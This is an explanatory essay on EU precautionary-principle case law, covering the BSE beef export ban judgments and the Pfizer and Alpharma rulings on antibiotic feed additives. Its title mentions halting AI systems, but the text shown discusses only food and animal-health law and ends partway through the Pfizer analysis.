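# EU precautionary case law: acting before a risk is proved, and what it means for halting AI systems

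## What does EU law mean by the precautionary principle?

In European Union law, the precautionary principle lets public authorities restrict a product or activity while scientists are still uncertain whether it poses a risk, or how large the risk is. The principle began in environmental policy. Today it comes up most often in public health disputes, as Donati observes in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law* (2021).

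Suppose early laboratory results link a food additive to liver damage in rats, and it will take five years to find out whether the additive harms people. Waiting could mean that people eat a harmful additive for five more years, while a ban could deprive a producer of a market for nothing. The authority cannot avoid choosing, because leaving the additive on sale is also a decision. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the fullest official treatment of this dilemma, the European Commission accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right answer.

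### Who acts and who reviews

The Commission, the EU's executive, adopts many individual measures, such as an emergency ban on a trade or the withdrawal of a product's authorisation. The Council, made up of member states' ministers, now usually legislates with the European Parliament. National authorities act in fields that EU legislation does not cover, or under clauses that let them take provisional measures, subject to EU supervision.

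Two courts in Luxembourg review what these authorities do. The Court of Justice is the EU's highest court. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, sits below it and hears the cases that companies bring against the EU institutions. Its judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. A member state, an institution or a sufficiently affected person or company can bring an action for annulment to ask the EU courts to strike down an act of an EU institution. A national court can also ask the Court of Justice what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. The Court of Justice answers in a preliminary ruling, and the national court then decides its own case. Disputes over national bans often reach the Court of Justice this way, typically because a trader facing prosecution has argued that the ban breaches EU law.

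### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely the harm is. A risk combines the probability of the harm with its seriousness. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which lawyers call the General Food Law, defines both terms for food and animal feed. A death cap mushroom is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, where it poses almost no risk, but it becomes a grave risk to anyone served a stew it has been chopped into.

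Scientists carry out the risk assessment, which has four steps. First, they identify the agent that may do harm. Second, they characterise the hazard by establishing what injury the agent causes, how severe it is and at what dose it appears. Third, they estimate exposure, meaning how likely people are to come into contact with the agent and with how much of it. Fourth, they use these findings to estimate how probable, frequent and severe the harm will be, and they state the remaining uncertainties. Where data are poor, they may assume the worst case. The European Commission concedes that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but values them because they make underestimating it unlikely.

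Uncertainty can arise at any of the four steps. Researchers may have measured the wrong variable, drawn too small a sample or used a model that fits badly. Data may be missing, or experts may disagree about how to interpret the data they have. Scientists routinely deal with such uncertainty by, for instance, extrapolating from animals to people, or dividing an apparently safe dose by a safety factor before recommending a daily limit. The Commission calls this a prudential approach and distinguishes it from the precautionary principle. The principle matters when these methods fail because scientists suspect a causal link but have not demonstrated it, and have nothing reliable to extrapolate from.

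The next step is risk management, in which the public authority decides whether and how to act. The authority sets the acceptable level of risk, the threshold above which society will not tolerate a risk. That is a political judgement, and scientists as such have no special standing to make it. Under the General Food Law, risk managers consider the scientists' findings along with other legitimate factors. The preamble lists societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, as well as the feasibility of controls. The decision to impose a ban therefore belongs to the authority, but it may not make that decision without consulting the experts.

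Lawyers also distinguish precaution from prevention. A cook who recognises a death cap and throws it away is practising prevention, because the cook knows the mushroom is poisonous, even if nobody could say which guest would have fallen ill. A cook who cannot identify a mushroom, but sees that it looks like a poisonous kind and keeps it out of the pot until an expert has checked it, is practising precaution. Without that resemblance, the cook would have no more reason to distrust the mushroom than any other food. Donati describes the difference as one of timing. Authorities traditionally acted once they had proof of a risk, but under the precautionary principle they act earlier, while the risk is still uncertain.

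### The Treaty, the Communication and the General Food Law

Precautionary thinking appeared first in national law, notably in Germany, and then in international environmental law. Under the best-known version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty brought the precautionary principle into the European Community's environmental provisions, as Ferri recounts in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (2025).

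Those provisions are now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union, 2012). Paragraph 2 bases environmental policy on the principles of precaution, preventive action, repairing damage at its source and making the polluter pay. It also provides for safeguard clauses that let member states take provisional measures for non-economic environmental reasons, subject to EU inspection. Paragraph 3 requires policymakers to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting. The article does not define precaution.

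The European Commission said in the Communication that the principle applies well beyond the environment, to human, animal and plant health. It also said that decision-makers and ultimately the courts must work out the principle's content, as they do with proportionality. The General Court agreed about the scope in its 2002 *Artegodan* judgment, which made precaution a general principle of EU law.

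In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization ruled against the Community's import ban on hormone-treated beef, and according to Ferri, that defeat pushed the Commission to write the Communication. The Council also asked for guidelines in April 1999. The Commission wanted to defend precaution abroad while stopping governments from using it to disguise protectionism, which helps to explain why so much of the document is about restraint. The Communication is guidance, and the Commission wrote that it does not alter the Treaty or any legislation.

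The European Commission treats whether to act and how to act as separate decisions. Before an authority may invoke the principle, someone must have identified potentially negative effects of a product, process or phenomenon, and scientists must have evaluated the available data as completely as they can. Their evaluation must leave the risk uncertain but give "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. The authority does not need proof of cause and effect, a known dose-response relationship, or a figure for the probability of harm. It should consider even a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. Once these conditions are met, the choice to act or not is "eminently political", and the possible responses include a ban, a research programme, a public warning and no measure at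 all.

If the authority does act, the Commission expects the measure to meet six conditions:

- Proportionality: the authority fits the measure to the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk. It considers less restrictive means that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another.
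- Non-discrimination: the authority treats comparable situations alike and does not single out products arbitrarily by where or how someone made them.
- Consistency: the measure is similar in nature and scope to those already in force in equivalent fields where the scientific data are complete.
- Costs and benefits: the authority compares acting with not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison takes in more than money, and the protection of health weighs more than economic considerations.
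- Review: the authority re-examines the measure as the science develops. It may keep the measure for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to bear, so the state of knowledge sets the duration and the calendar does not.
- Responsibility for evidence: the measure can assign to someone the task of producing the missing data.

The sixth condition concerns the burden of proof. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already show by law that a product is safe before selling it. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to the official summary in EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. An authority taking a precautionary measure may shift that burden to the producer or importer case by case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule.

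The Commission's Communication is looser than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration in one respect and stricter in another. Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Under the Communication, the public authority chooses its own level of protection, so a lesser harm can justify action if that level is high. But the authority must first obtain a scientific evaluation and must keep within the six conditions, none of which appears in Principle 15 apart from a hint of cost-benefit thinking in the words "cost-effective". Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, rank Principle 15 as weak precaution and the Communication as moderate. They reserve "strong" for the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 text by scientists, lawyers and activists under which the proponent of an activity must prove it safe. They also examined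 15 pieces of EU legislation and judicial decisions to see whether legislators and courts had followed the Commission's guidance. Legislators had followed it unevenly. Courts were more consistent, and tended to require plausible evidence of a potential hazard before they accepted precaution. The researchers chose this small sample for its theoretical interest, so the result indicates only a tendency.

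Donati writes that EU legislation, like the Treaty, refers to the principle without defining it. The General Food Law is an exception. Its Article 7 is binding, though only for food and feed. The legislators explained in the preamble that governments had invoked precaution in ways that blocked trade, and that the EU needed a uniform basis for its use. Article 7 applies when an assessment of the available information identifies possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may then adopt the provisional measures necessary for the high level of health protection chosen in the EU, until further information allows a more comprehensive risk assessment.

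Under that sentence, the authority must first make an assessment, though it may be incomplete. A possibility of harm is enough for it to act. "May" gives the authority a power and, on its face, no duty. "Provisional" ties the measure to the search for better evidence. Under the second paragraph of Article 7, the measure must also be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, with regard to technical and economic feasibility. The authority must review the measure within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk and the kind of information still missing.

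### Caution before the principle had a name

The Court of Justice had allowed precautionary measures for more than a decade before the term "precautionary principle" entered the Treaty. The early cases were about trade in food within the common market. The EEC Treaty ordinarily barred member states from keeping out each other's goods, but it allowed an exception to protect human health. Traders asked whether that exception covered products that nobody had shown to be harmful.

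In the first of these cases, the Dutch authorities prosecuted a manufacturer for adding a preservative, the antibiotic nisin, to processed cheese. Dutch law used a positive list, which *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Warner* (1980) describes as a system of expressly permitting certain additives reckoned to be harmless. (An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court.) The Amsterdam appeal court asked the European Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, which the Court gave in *Officier van Justitie v Kaasfabriek Eyssen* (1981). Research had given no clear answer on whether nisin endangered health, but the Court accepted the ban. According to Ferri, it relied on the fact that the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization had undertaken studies of the risk from nisin in all sources, not just cheese. The Court thus treated unfinished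 research as support for the government's case, because it showed that the concern was serious and the question still open.

In *Sandoz* (1983), the European Court of Justice considered a Dutch law that prohibited food and drink with added vitamins unless they were authorised. People need vitamins in small amounts, but some do harm in large ones, so the danger depends on what else a person eats. The Court held that where the science is uncertain and the Community has not harmonised the rules, each member state may decide how far to protect its population, taking national eating habits into account. The Court added a condition later that year in *Van Bennekom* (1983), which concerned vitamin preparations in concentrated or pharmaceutical form. A state may prohibit their sale only if its authorities grant marketing authorisations whenever these are compatible with protecting health.

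*Melkunie* (1984) concerned pasteurised milk containing micro-organisms that do not themselves cause disease but become a danger above a certain number. The data did not show what that number was. The Court let the member state set a limit low enough to protect even some particularly sensitive consumers. It accepted a limit on quantity rather than a requirement that milk contain no micro-organisms, and it told member states to pay due regard to the free movement of goods. Ferri's description of this as a "zero tolerance approach" therefore overstates the ruling.

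None of these judgments contains the phrase "precautionary principle". Their reasoning also applies only to national measures, because it rests on each member state's freedom to choose how much risk to accept where there were no common rules. The Court did not decide until the BSE judgments of 1998 whether the Community's own institutions could act against a danger that nobody had yet proved, and close a whole export trade to do so.

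## What did the Court decide in the BSE cases?

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets first identified in the United Kingdom in 1986. It belongs to the same family as scrapie, a disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human illness that mostly affects older people. Cattle probably caught BSE from feed made with the remains of infected animals. An infected cow could look healthy for years, and no test could detect the disease in a living animal during that time.

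In 1988 the UK government banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants. The next year it banned from human food the organs most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord. The European Commission later limited which British cattle and beef could go to other member states. Nobody had shown that people could catch BSE. There was also no evidence that eating scrapie-infected sheep caused CJD, and British officials hoped BSE would prove just as harmless to people.

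From 1990, scientists found that domestic cats, which do not get scrapie, could catch BSE through food, as van Zwanenberg and Millstone recount in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*. That May the government's expert advisers, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), told policymakers that they could not justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans. In June the agriculture minister assured Parliament that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that science had clearly established this.

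### The week of 20 March 1996

On 20 March 1996, SEAC reported ten cases of a new variant of CJD in people under 42. It had no direct evidence of a link with BSE, but in the absence of a credible alternative, it concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. That afternoon, the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that there was still no scientific proof that beef could transmit BSE to people (Hansard 1996).

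SEAC recommended that supervised plants debone the carcasses of cattle over 30 months old, and that farmers stop giving mammalian meat and bone meal to any farm animal. The government announced measures on both points the same day. SEAC added that the risk from eating beef was likely to be extremely small if the government carried out the recommendations. But several member states and other countries stopped importing British beef.

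On 22 March the Scientific Veterinary Committee, which advised the Commission, concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. But it had always considered this possible. It recommended applying the UK's new deboning rule to trade between member states, but did not recommend an export ban. The Court's Advocate General wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (1997) that the committee had said it would welcome any Community measure against the disease. One committee member, Dr Ring, attached a warning that the reassuring data on muscle meat came from only nine cattle.

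SEAC met again and on 24 March repeated its advice, stressing that it could not confirm a causal link. It also could not measure the risk, because its members did not know how easily the disease might pass from cattle to people, how infectious many of the tissues were, or whether there was a dose too small to do harm.

On 27 March the European Commission adopted *Commission Decision 96/239/EC* (1996). It banned the UK from exporting live cattle, their semen and embryos, beef, meat-and-bone meal, and any cattle product that might end up in food, feed, medicines or cosmetics to any country. The Commission wrote in the preamble that it could take no definitive position on whether humans could catch BSE but could not exclude the risk. It called the ban temporary and promised an inspection, a detailed scientific study and then a review, but set no end date. The UK had to report every two weeks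 on its controls.

All this took seven days. *The Lancet* did not publish the findings on the ten patients until 6 April, according to a parliamentary answer by the Prime Minister (John Major Archive, *PMQT Written Answers*, 1996). The Commission had therefore stopped the trade before other scientists could read the research behind SEAC's warning.

### The UK's challenge

The Commission based the ban on two directives about veterinary checks, which allowed it to adopt "the necessary measures" after an outbreak of any disease "likely to constitute a serious hazard" to animals or people. In May 1996 the UK asked the Court of Justice to annul the ban. The Court refused that July to suspend the ban in the meantime, and upheld it in full on 5 May 1998 in *United Kingdom v Commission*.

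The UK first argued that nothing new had happened. BSE was ten years old, and the existing controls were already based on the possibility that people might catch it. SEAC had traced the ten cases to exposure before 1989, so the UK said SEAC's announcement concerned a danger that the offal ban had since dealt with. The UK added that its controls were working, because the number of sick cattle was falling sharply. It argued that sealing off a territory makes sense against foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads through the air, but not against a disease that cattle catch from feed.

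The UK also argued that the Commission could have taken milder measures, by banning the riskiest tissues throughout the Community or by stopping the sale of beef from British cattle over 30 months old, perhaps with stricter export conditions for younger animals. It accused the Commission of acting to calm shoppers and rescue the beef market, citing the preamble's mention of "serious concern among consumers".

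The Court rejected the accusation about motive because the preamble, read as a whole, showed that the Commission was concerned about the risk of transmission to people.

The Court held that the directives existed so that the Commission could intervene quickly. That purpose would fail if the Commission had to ignore important new information about a disease merely because the disease was old. The Court found that enough had changed for the Commission to act, because SEAC had turned the link with CJD from a "theoretical hypothesis" into "a possibility". Nine paragraphs later in the judgment, it described the same information as establishing a "probable link". These are different standards, and SEAC had said on 24 March that it could not confirm any causal link. The judges did not explain which degree of likelihood the law required.

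### Paragraph 99

The European Court of Justice treated the argument about milder measures as a question of proportionality. In paragraph 96 it restated the usual test, under which a measure must be appropriate and necessary, the institution must choose the least onerous suitable option, and the disadvantages must not be excessive for the aim. In paragraph 97 it said that, because agricultural policy involves political responsibility, it would intervene only if the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". The UK therefore could not win just by describing a milder measure that might have worked.

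The Court then found that there was great uncertainty in March 1996 about the risks from cattle, beef and derived products. Paragraph 99 states the rule the case is known for. When it is uncertain whether risks to human health exist, or how large they are, the institutions may act before "the reality and seriousness of those risks" are completely clear.

The judges never used the words "precautionary principle". This is odd, because they supported paragraph 99 with the Treaty's environmental article, which had included the principle since Maastricht. From that article they cited the protection of human health, the high level of protection, preventive action and the duty to build environmental protection into other policies, but not precaution. Ferri, writing in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, sides with commentators who find the principle implicit in the reasoning. He also notes that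 the ruling extended precaution beyond the environment to health and strongly influenced the drafting of Article 7 of the General Food Law.

### The ban, product by product

The UK had asked the Court to strike out at least parts of the ban, so the judges went through the products in turn.

Earlier rules had limited live exports to calves under six months old whose mothers were not known or suspected to have BSE. The UK said that these calves had never eaten suspect feed. The Court replied that scientists did not know whether a cow could infect her calf. The UK also had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be certain that a particular mother was healthy.

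For beef, BSE's long incubation period meant that every animal aged six months or more had to be treated as possibly infected. The UK relied on its rules for removing dangerous tissue, but inspectors began unannounced visits only in May 1995, and they then found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking those rules. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the figure at 48%. Even careful butchery leaves some nervous and lymphatic tissue in the meat, and the Court also cited Dr Ring's doubts about muscle.

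The Court spent one sentence on semen and embryos, saying that when the Commission acted, nobody had definitively excluded transmission from parent to offspring. The UK had argued that the Scientific Veterinary Committee had already cleared semen, while the Commission answered that it had no recent opinion and that research was continuing. The committee later reported, on 26 April 1996, that semen presented no risk, and the Commission lifted that part of the ban on 11 June. Tesauro thought this irrelevant, because lifting a ban later does not prove that it was unnecessary at the start. He was right about that, since the Court was judging the decision on what the Commission knew in March. But "not definitively excluded" is a very low bar, and the Court's reasoning is weakest on this point.

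The Court also upheld the ban on exporting gelatin and tallow (rendered fat). It cited no evidence that either product carried the infection, but found that the Commission had shown "appropriate caution" by banning them until it had examined the whole situation. In the same June decision, the Commission agreed to allow these exports if manufacturers used specified methods and the UK carried out official checks.

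The Court upheld the ban's worldwide scope because British beef might have returned to the Community through another country, perhaps in processed form. It also rejected the UK's discrimination complaint because almost all of Europe's BSE cases were British, so it did not regard other member states as comparable.

The Court dismissed the UK's milder alternatives in a single paragraph, citing the seriousness of the risk, the urgency and the temporary nature of the ban. It did not assess how well each alternative would have worked. Tesauro had gone a little further, calling the proposals too vague to take seriously and noting that some resembled British measures whose effectiveness was already in doubt.

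### What carried the judgment

The possible harm was a fatal illness with no known cure, which the Court mentioned just before approving the attempt to contain BSE within the UK. SEAC's statement also mattered because it reflected a significant change in what experts believed. Without that change, the UK's point that BSE was an old problem would have been much harder to answer.

The failures in British slaughterhouses and cattle records may have mattered as much as the scientific uncertainty. A government that already has controls can question the need for a ban, but the UK had no convincing answer to the evidence that people were ignoring its controls. The Commission told the Court that more than 11,000 BSE cases had never been traced to their herd of origin. Tesauro wrote that a ban limited to animals from affected herds would have been adequate if the UK had reliably marked its cattle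 and monitored their movements. Better records could therefore have made the total ban disproportionate, even with the same uncertainty about the human disease.

The Court relied most on urgency and the promise of review where the evidence was weakest. For beef, it could point to dirty abattoirs and residual nerve tissue, but for gelatin it could cite little except that the Commission had acted in an emergency and intended to review the ban. The same reasoning probably would not have supported a permanent ban on gelatin.

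### The farmers' case

The National Farmers' Union and nine businesses challenged the ban differently, by suing the UK authorities that were enforcing it. The High Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. The same thirteen judges decided both cases on the same day. The European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998) repeats the core sentence word for word in paragraph 63, and most of the surrounding reasoning is identical.

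To justify the ban on beef, the Court described the Scientific Veterinary Committee's opinion of 22 March in detail, even though the committee had recommended measures well short of a ban. The judges used the opinion to show that the risk was uncertain, but did not treat the committee's recommendations as a limit on what the Commission could do. This fits the distinction between assessing a risk and deciding how to manage it.

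The farmers also objected that the ban had no end date and was ruinous for their industry. The Court replied only that the Commission had described the ban as temporary and had accepted the need to review it. An association of sheep exporters, which had joined the case, complained that the cattle ban had also stopped the live sheep trade because ferries could not run profitably with sheep alone. The Court did not address this complaint separately.

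### What people learned later

SEAC was right about the link between BSE and variant CJD. In 1996 and 1997 researchers found that the two diseases shared distinctive features not found in scrapie or ordinary CJD. But nobody could yet say how many people would die. As late as 1999, according to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, the possible number of further cases ranged from about a hundred to a million.

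The death toll turned out to be near the bottom of that range. By 10 February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 deaths from variant CJD in the UK, with no known patient still alive. Half the victims died at 28 or younger. The unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Surveillance in the UK* (2025) dates the last known case to 2016. However, surveys of appendix and tonsil tissue suggest that more people may carry the infection without symptoms.

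These deaths show that the danger was real, but the number of lives the export ban saved cannot be inferred from them. SEAC attributed the first cases to beef eaten before the end of 1989, so the 1996 ban came too late to prevent them.

The temporary ban lasted ten years. In March 1998, a few weeks before the judgments, the Council replaced the Commission's decision with its own and kept most of the restrictions. From 1999 the UK could export deboned beef from cattle born after 1 August 1996. According to a European Parliament summary, exporters had to show that each animal was between 6 and 30 months old, that its movements had been recorded throughout its life and that its mother had not developed BSE.

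Before exports could fully reopen, the UK had to correct the failings in tracing and enforcement that had helped it lose the case. The European Commission required fewer than 200 BSE cases per million adult cattle and a satisfactory inspection of British controls. It found both conditions met in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 657/2006* (2006), and exports resumed on 3 May 2006, as Defra (2006), the UK's environment and food department, announced.

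Earlier action would have been far cheaper. In 1987 and the first half of 1988, vets recorded about 1,200 cattle with visible symptoms of BSE, and most of those animals went into human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for destroying these cattle would have cost around £1.5 million. By 1998, the UK's agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001, and the country had lost beef exports worth £700 million a year. Delay did not cause all of these costs, because BSE was already widespread when vets discovered it.

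The two researchers blame an agriculture ministry that had to promote the food industry while also protecting the public from it. The official BSE Inquiry judged the government less harshly. It concluded that ministers had wanted to protect human health and had generally chosen appropriate policies, though these were often late and poorly enforced. It was more critical of what they told the public. According to its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), the government did not conceal the growing scientific doubts, but it never told the public that transmission to humans had come to seem more likely.

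The Commission had been slow as well. British exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the Community doubled between 1988 and 1989, after the UK banned the meal from its own cattle feed. In the summer of 1989 the Commission asked the UK to stop these exports, and the UK refused. The Commission waited until 1994 to require all member states to stop feeding the meal to ruminants, and until 27 March 1996 to ban the British exports.

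## What test did Pfizer and Alpharma lay down?

The Court of Justice upheld the BSE ban without saying how likely a danger must be before the institutions may act. Four years later the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, had to be more precise. Two drug companies challenged a ban the Council had adopted when there was no emergency. In one case the EU's expert committee had concluded that the evidence did not justify a ban, and in the other it had given no opinion.

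The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected both challenges on 11 September 2002. Its judgments in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* and *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* set out, in almost identical words, what an authority must do before it can rely on the precautionary principle.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

For decades farmers had mixed small doses of antibiotics into the feed of healthy pigs, poultry and calves, because the animals then grew faster on less food. The antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria in the animal's gut and leaves resistant ones to multiply. This harms people only if the resistance reaches them and then weakens a medicine they need. Resistant bacteria on contaminated meat, for example, might settle in the human gut or pass their resistance genes to bacteria already living there. Bacteria that resist one antibiotic may also resist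 chemically related ones, which scientists call cross-resistance. An antibiotic used only on farms can therefore still make a related human medicine less effective.

Scientists broadly agreed in 1998 that overuse of antibiotics in human medicine was the main cause of resistance in people. Many also accepted that growth promoters contributed, but they disagreed about how often resistance passed from animals to people and how much it mattered. Nobody had established that resistance passed from animals to people in the case of either company's product, and the Council did not claim otherwise.

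Sweden had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Its terms of accession to the EU let it keep its own rules until 31 December 1998 and required the EU to decide by then on any Swedish request to change the common rules. Sweden asked the EU to withdraw all antibiotic growth promoters. On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew four of them from animal feed: virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate. It chose antibiotics that doctors also used or that were known to produce cross-resistance to human medicines. The ban applied from 1 January 1999, with six months' grace in countries without an existing ban, and the Commission had to re-examine it before the end of 2000. According to European Voice (1999), the ban covered half of the eight antibiotic feed additives on the European market and was likely to cost the industry €180 million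 a year.

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area. The Council argued that neither company could challenge the ban because it was a general rule. The General Court let both cases proceed, partly because the ban had cut short the procedure in which each company was seeking a new authorisation. In June 1999, the court's president had refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending.

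### What scientists knew about virginiamycin

Virginiamycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins. Farmers had used it for more than thirty years, but doctors had never prescribed it. French doctors did prescribe a related drug, pristinamycin, and another, Synercid, was close to authorisation for human use. Doctors had made little use of streptogramins, but these drugs could become a last resort against two bacteria that infect hospital patients, *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. Resistance to vancomycin, the main treatment for such infections, was growing.

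Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 under a clause that let member states take provisional safeguard measures. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory had reported many signs that the additive favoured resistant *E. faecium* in pigs and chickens. The same bacteria resisted pristinamycin and Synercid. Researchers had also found a resistance gene, *satA*, in some of the animal bacteria and in bacteria from infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, and could not rule out that the gene could pass between animal and human bacteria. It conceded that there was no "acute threat to public health", because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but it was concerned that they might need them later.

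The Commission consulted the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). In its opinion of 10 July 1998, which the General Court reproduces in *Pfizer*, SCAN shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals. But it found no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut, and concluded that the Danish data did not justify the ban.

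SCAN reasoned that existing treatments still worked in Denmark, where under 1% of *S. aureus* strains resisted methicillin, another important antibiotic, compared with 8% in the United Kingdom and 30% in France. It also pointed out that French doctors and farmers had both been using streptogramins for over twenty years without seriously reducing pristinamycin's effectiveness. Danish researchers had shown in a laboratory that bacteria could exchange the resistance gene, but SCAN called the test artificial because they had used a single strain as both donor and recipient and had chosen it for how readily it exchanged genes. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance came from livestock. It was firmly convinced that no risk would materialise while scientists collected them, and it expected monitoring to reveal any significant rise in resistance.

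A week later Denmark produced a new study. Researchers had observed *satA* moving between strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of live rats, whereas the earlier test had been done in glassware. Denmark asked SCAN to reconsider. SCAN discussed the study on 5 November and recorded in a single sentence that it brought no new information on the subject.

SCAN may have had a good reason, but it did not write one down. The study's title describes the strains as isogenic, meaning genetically almost identical, and SCAN had already warned that closely related bacteria exchange genes more readily.

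### The six steps

The General Court did not number its requirements, but they can be arranged as six steps. The paragraph numbers for the first four steps refer to *Alpharma*, and the matching passages come thirteen paragraphs earlier in *Pfizer*.

1. The authority fixes the acceptable level of risk. Paragraph 164 describes this as a "critical probability threshold" for harm to health and for its seriousness. Under paragraph 166, the authority may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be, whether it might be delayed, and how concrete the risk appears in the light of existing knowledge.
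2. Independent experts assess the risk as thoroughly as circumstances allow. Their advice must meet the principles of "excellence, independence and transparency" (paragraph 172). A full assessment may be impossible because the data are missing, and paragraph 173 allows the authority to act anyway, at very short notice if necessary.
3. The data must lift the risk above conjecture, though they need not prove it. Paragraph 156 rules out measures founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Under paragraph 157, the risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts.
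4. The authority chooses whether to act or to wait for more research. Paragraph 174 makes that choice depend on the level of risk it considers unacceptable.
5. The measure must be proportionate. Paragraph 324 of *Alpharma* restates the test from the BSE judgments. The General Court treats the comparison of costs and benefits as part of this step.
6. An authority that departs from its experts' opinion must give reasons of equal scientific quality. Paragraph 199 of *Pfizer* requires a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The authority can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can also use the parts it accepts.

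The General Court described setting the threshold for tolerable risk as part of risk assessment, whereas the General Food Law makes it part of risk management. The difference is mainly in terminology, because the political authority sets the threshold in both schemes.

In the BSE judgments, the Court of Justice had referred to both "a possibility" and a "probable link", which left the required level of evidence unclear. The third step partly resolves this. The General Court required more than speculation but less than proof, without setting a percentage. The institutions had to show that their assessment was as thorough as possible and gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that a risk existed.

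The second and sixth steps compensate for the authority's freedom elsewhere. Judges generally annul a complex technical decision only for a manifest error, so a company is unlikely to win a case that rests only on a disagreement about bacteria. The General Court said this makes procedural guarantees even more important, especially the authority's duty to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially.

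### Why zero risk cannot be the standard

No experiment can prove that an antibiotic in feed poses no risk, now or in the future. If a purely hypothetical risk were enough for a ban, an authority could therefore withdraw any additive it chose, and no evidence from the manufacturer could prevent it. The General Court added that the rules on feed additives already contained a precaution, since companies needed authorisation before selling these products. Conjecture was therefore an especially poor reason to withdraw an authorised product.

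The Treaty requires a high level of health protection, but the judges held that this level need not be the highest technically possible. An authority cannot aim to eliminate every risk.

The authority may still choose to tolerate very little risk. In the preamble to the regulation, the Council wrote that it wanted to avoid the risk of making human medicines less effective, which is close to asking for no risk at all. The General Court accepted that aim because it thought the Council had identified a risk with some scientific support. In practice, the rule against zero risk stops an authority from substituting caution for evidence more than it limits how cautious the authority may be.

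Alpharma accused the Council of taking a zero-risk approach to bacitracin zinc. The judges replied in *Alpharma* that the Council had banned only the group of antibiotics for which most scientists thought a transfer of resistance most likely. It had left on the market antibiotics that doctors did not use and that were not known to cause cross-resistance to medicines they did use. A zero-risk policy would have removed those as well.

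### Resistance that may never go away

Both companies argued that little harm would follow even if resistance reached people. Pfizer said that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully. Alpharma said that doctors hardly used bacitracin zinc and had better alternatives.

The General Court answered that low resistance in Denmark could not settle the matter, because the Council was legislating for the whole Community. The court also relied on resistance being a "virtually irreversible phenomenon", as it put it in *Pfizer*. In *Alpharma* it explained that resistance disappears, if at all, only long after farmers stop using the antibiotic. New antibiotics were also becoming harder to find. The Council could therefore try to preserve as many existing ones as possible, including drugs that doctors seldom needed.

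This reasoning weakens SCAN's advice to wait. SCAN expected no harm for several years and thought monitoring would detect a rise in resistance. If the danger were reversible, it would be sensible to monitor and withdraw the additive at the first bad sign. But if resistance hardly ever recedes, withdrawing the additive may no longer help by the time monitoring detects a rise. An authority can reasonably act earlier, and on weaker evidence, when it may not be able to undo the harm later.

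Irreversibility matters in the first and fourth steps, where the authority decides how much risk to accept and whether to wait. It does not make a transfer of resistance any more likely, so the authority still needs evidence for the third step that the harm might occur.

### Overruling the committee

Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had reached the opposite conclusion from its own experts. The Council's lawyers answered at the hearing that SCAN advised the Commission, so nothing in SCAN's opinion could influence the Council. The General Court rejected this argument. The Council had ordered no assessment of its own and had endorsed a Commission proposal based mainly on SCAN's opinion, so it was bound by the same assessment.

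But the General Court agreed that SCAN's conclusions were not binding. An expert committee analyses the facts and answers the questions put to it. The institution must then check whether the committee's reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant, and decide what to do. The judges also gave the constitutional reason that the Commission answers to the European Parliament, whereas the committee's members have no democratic mandate, and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

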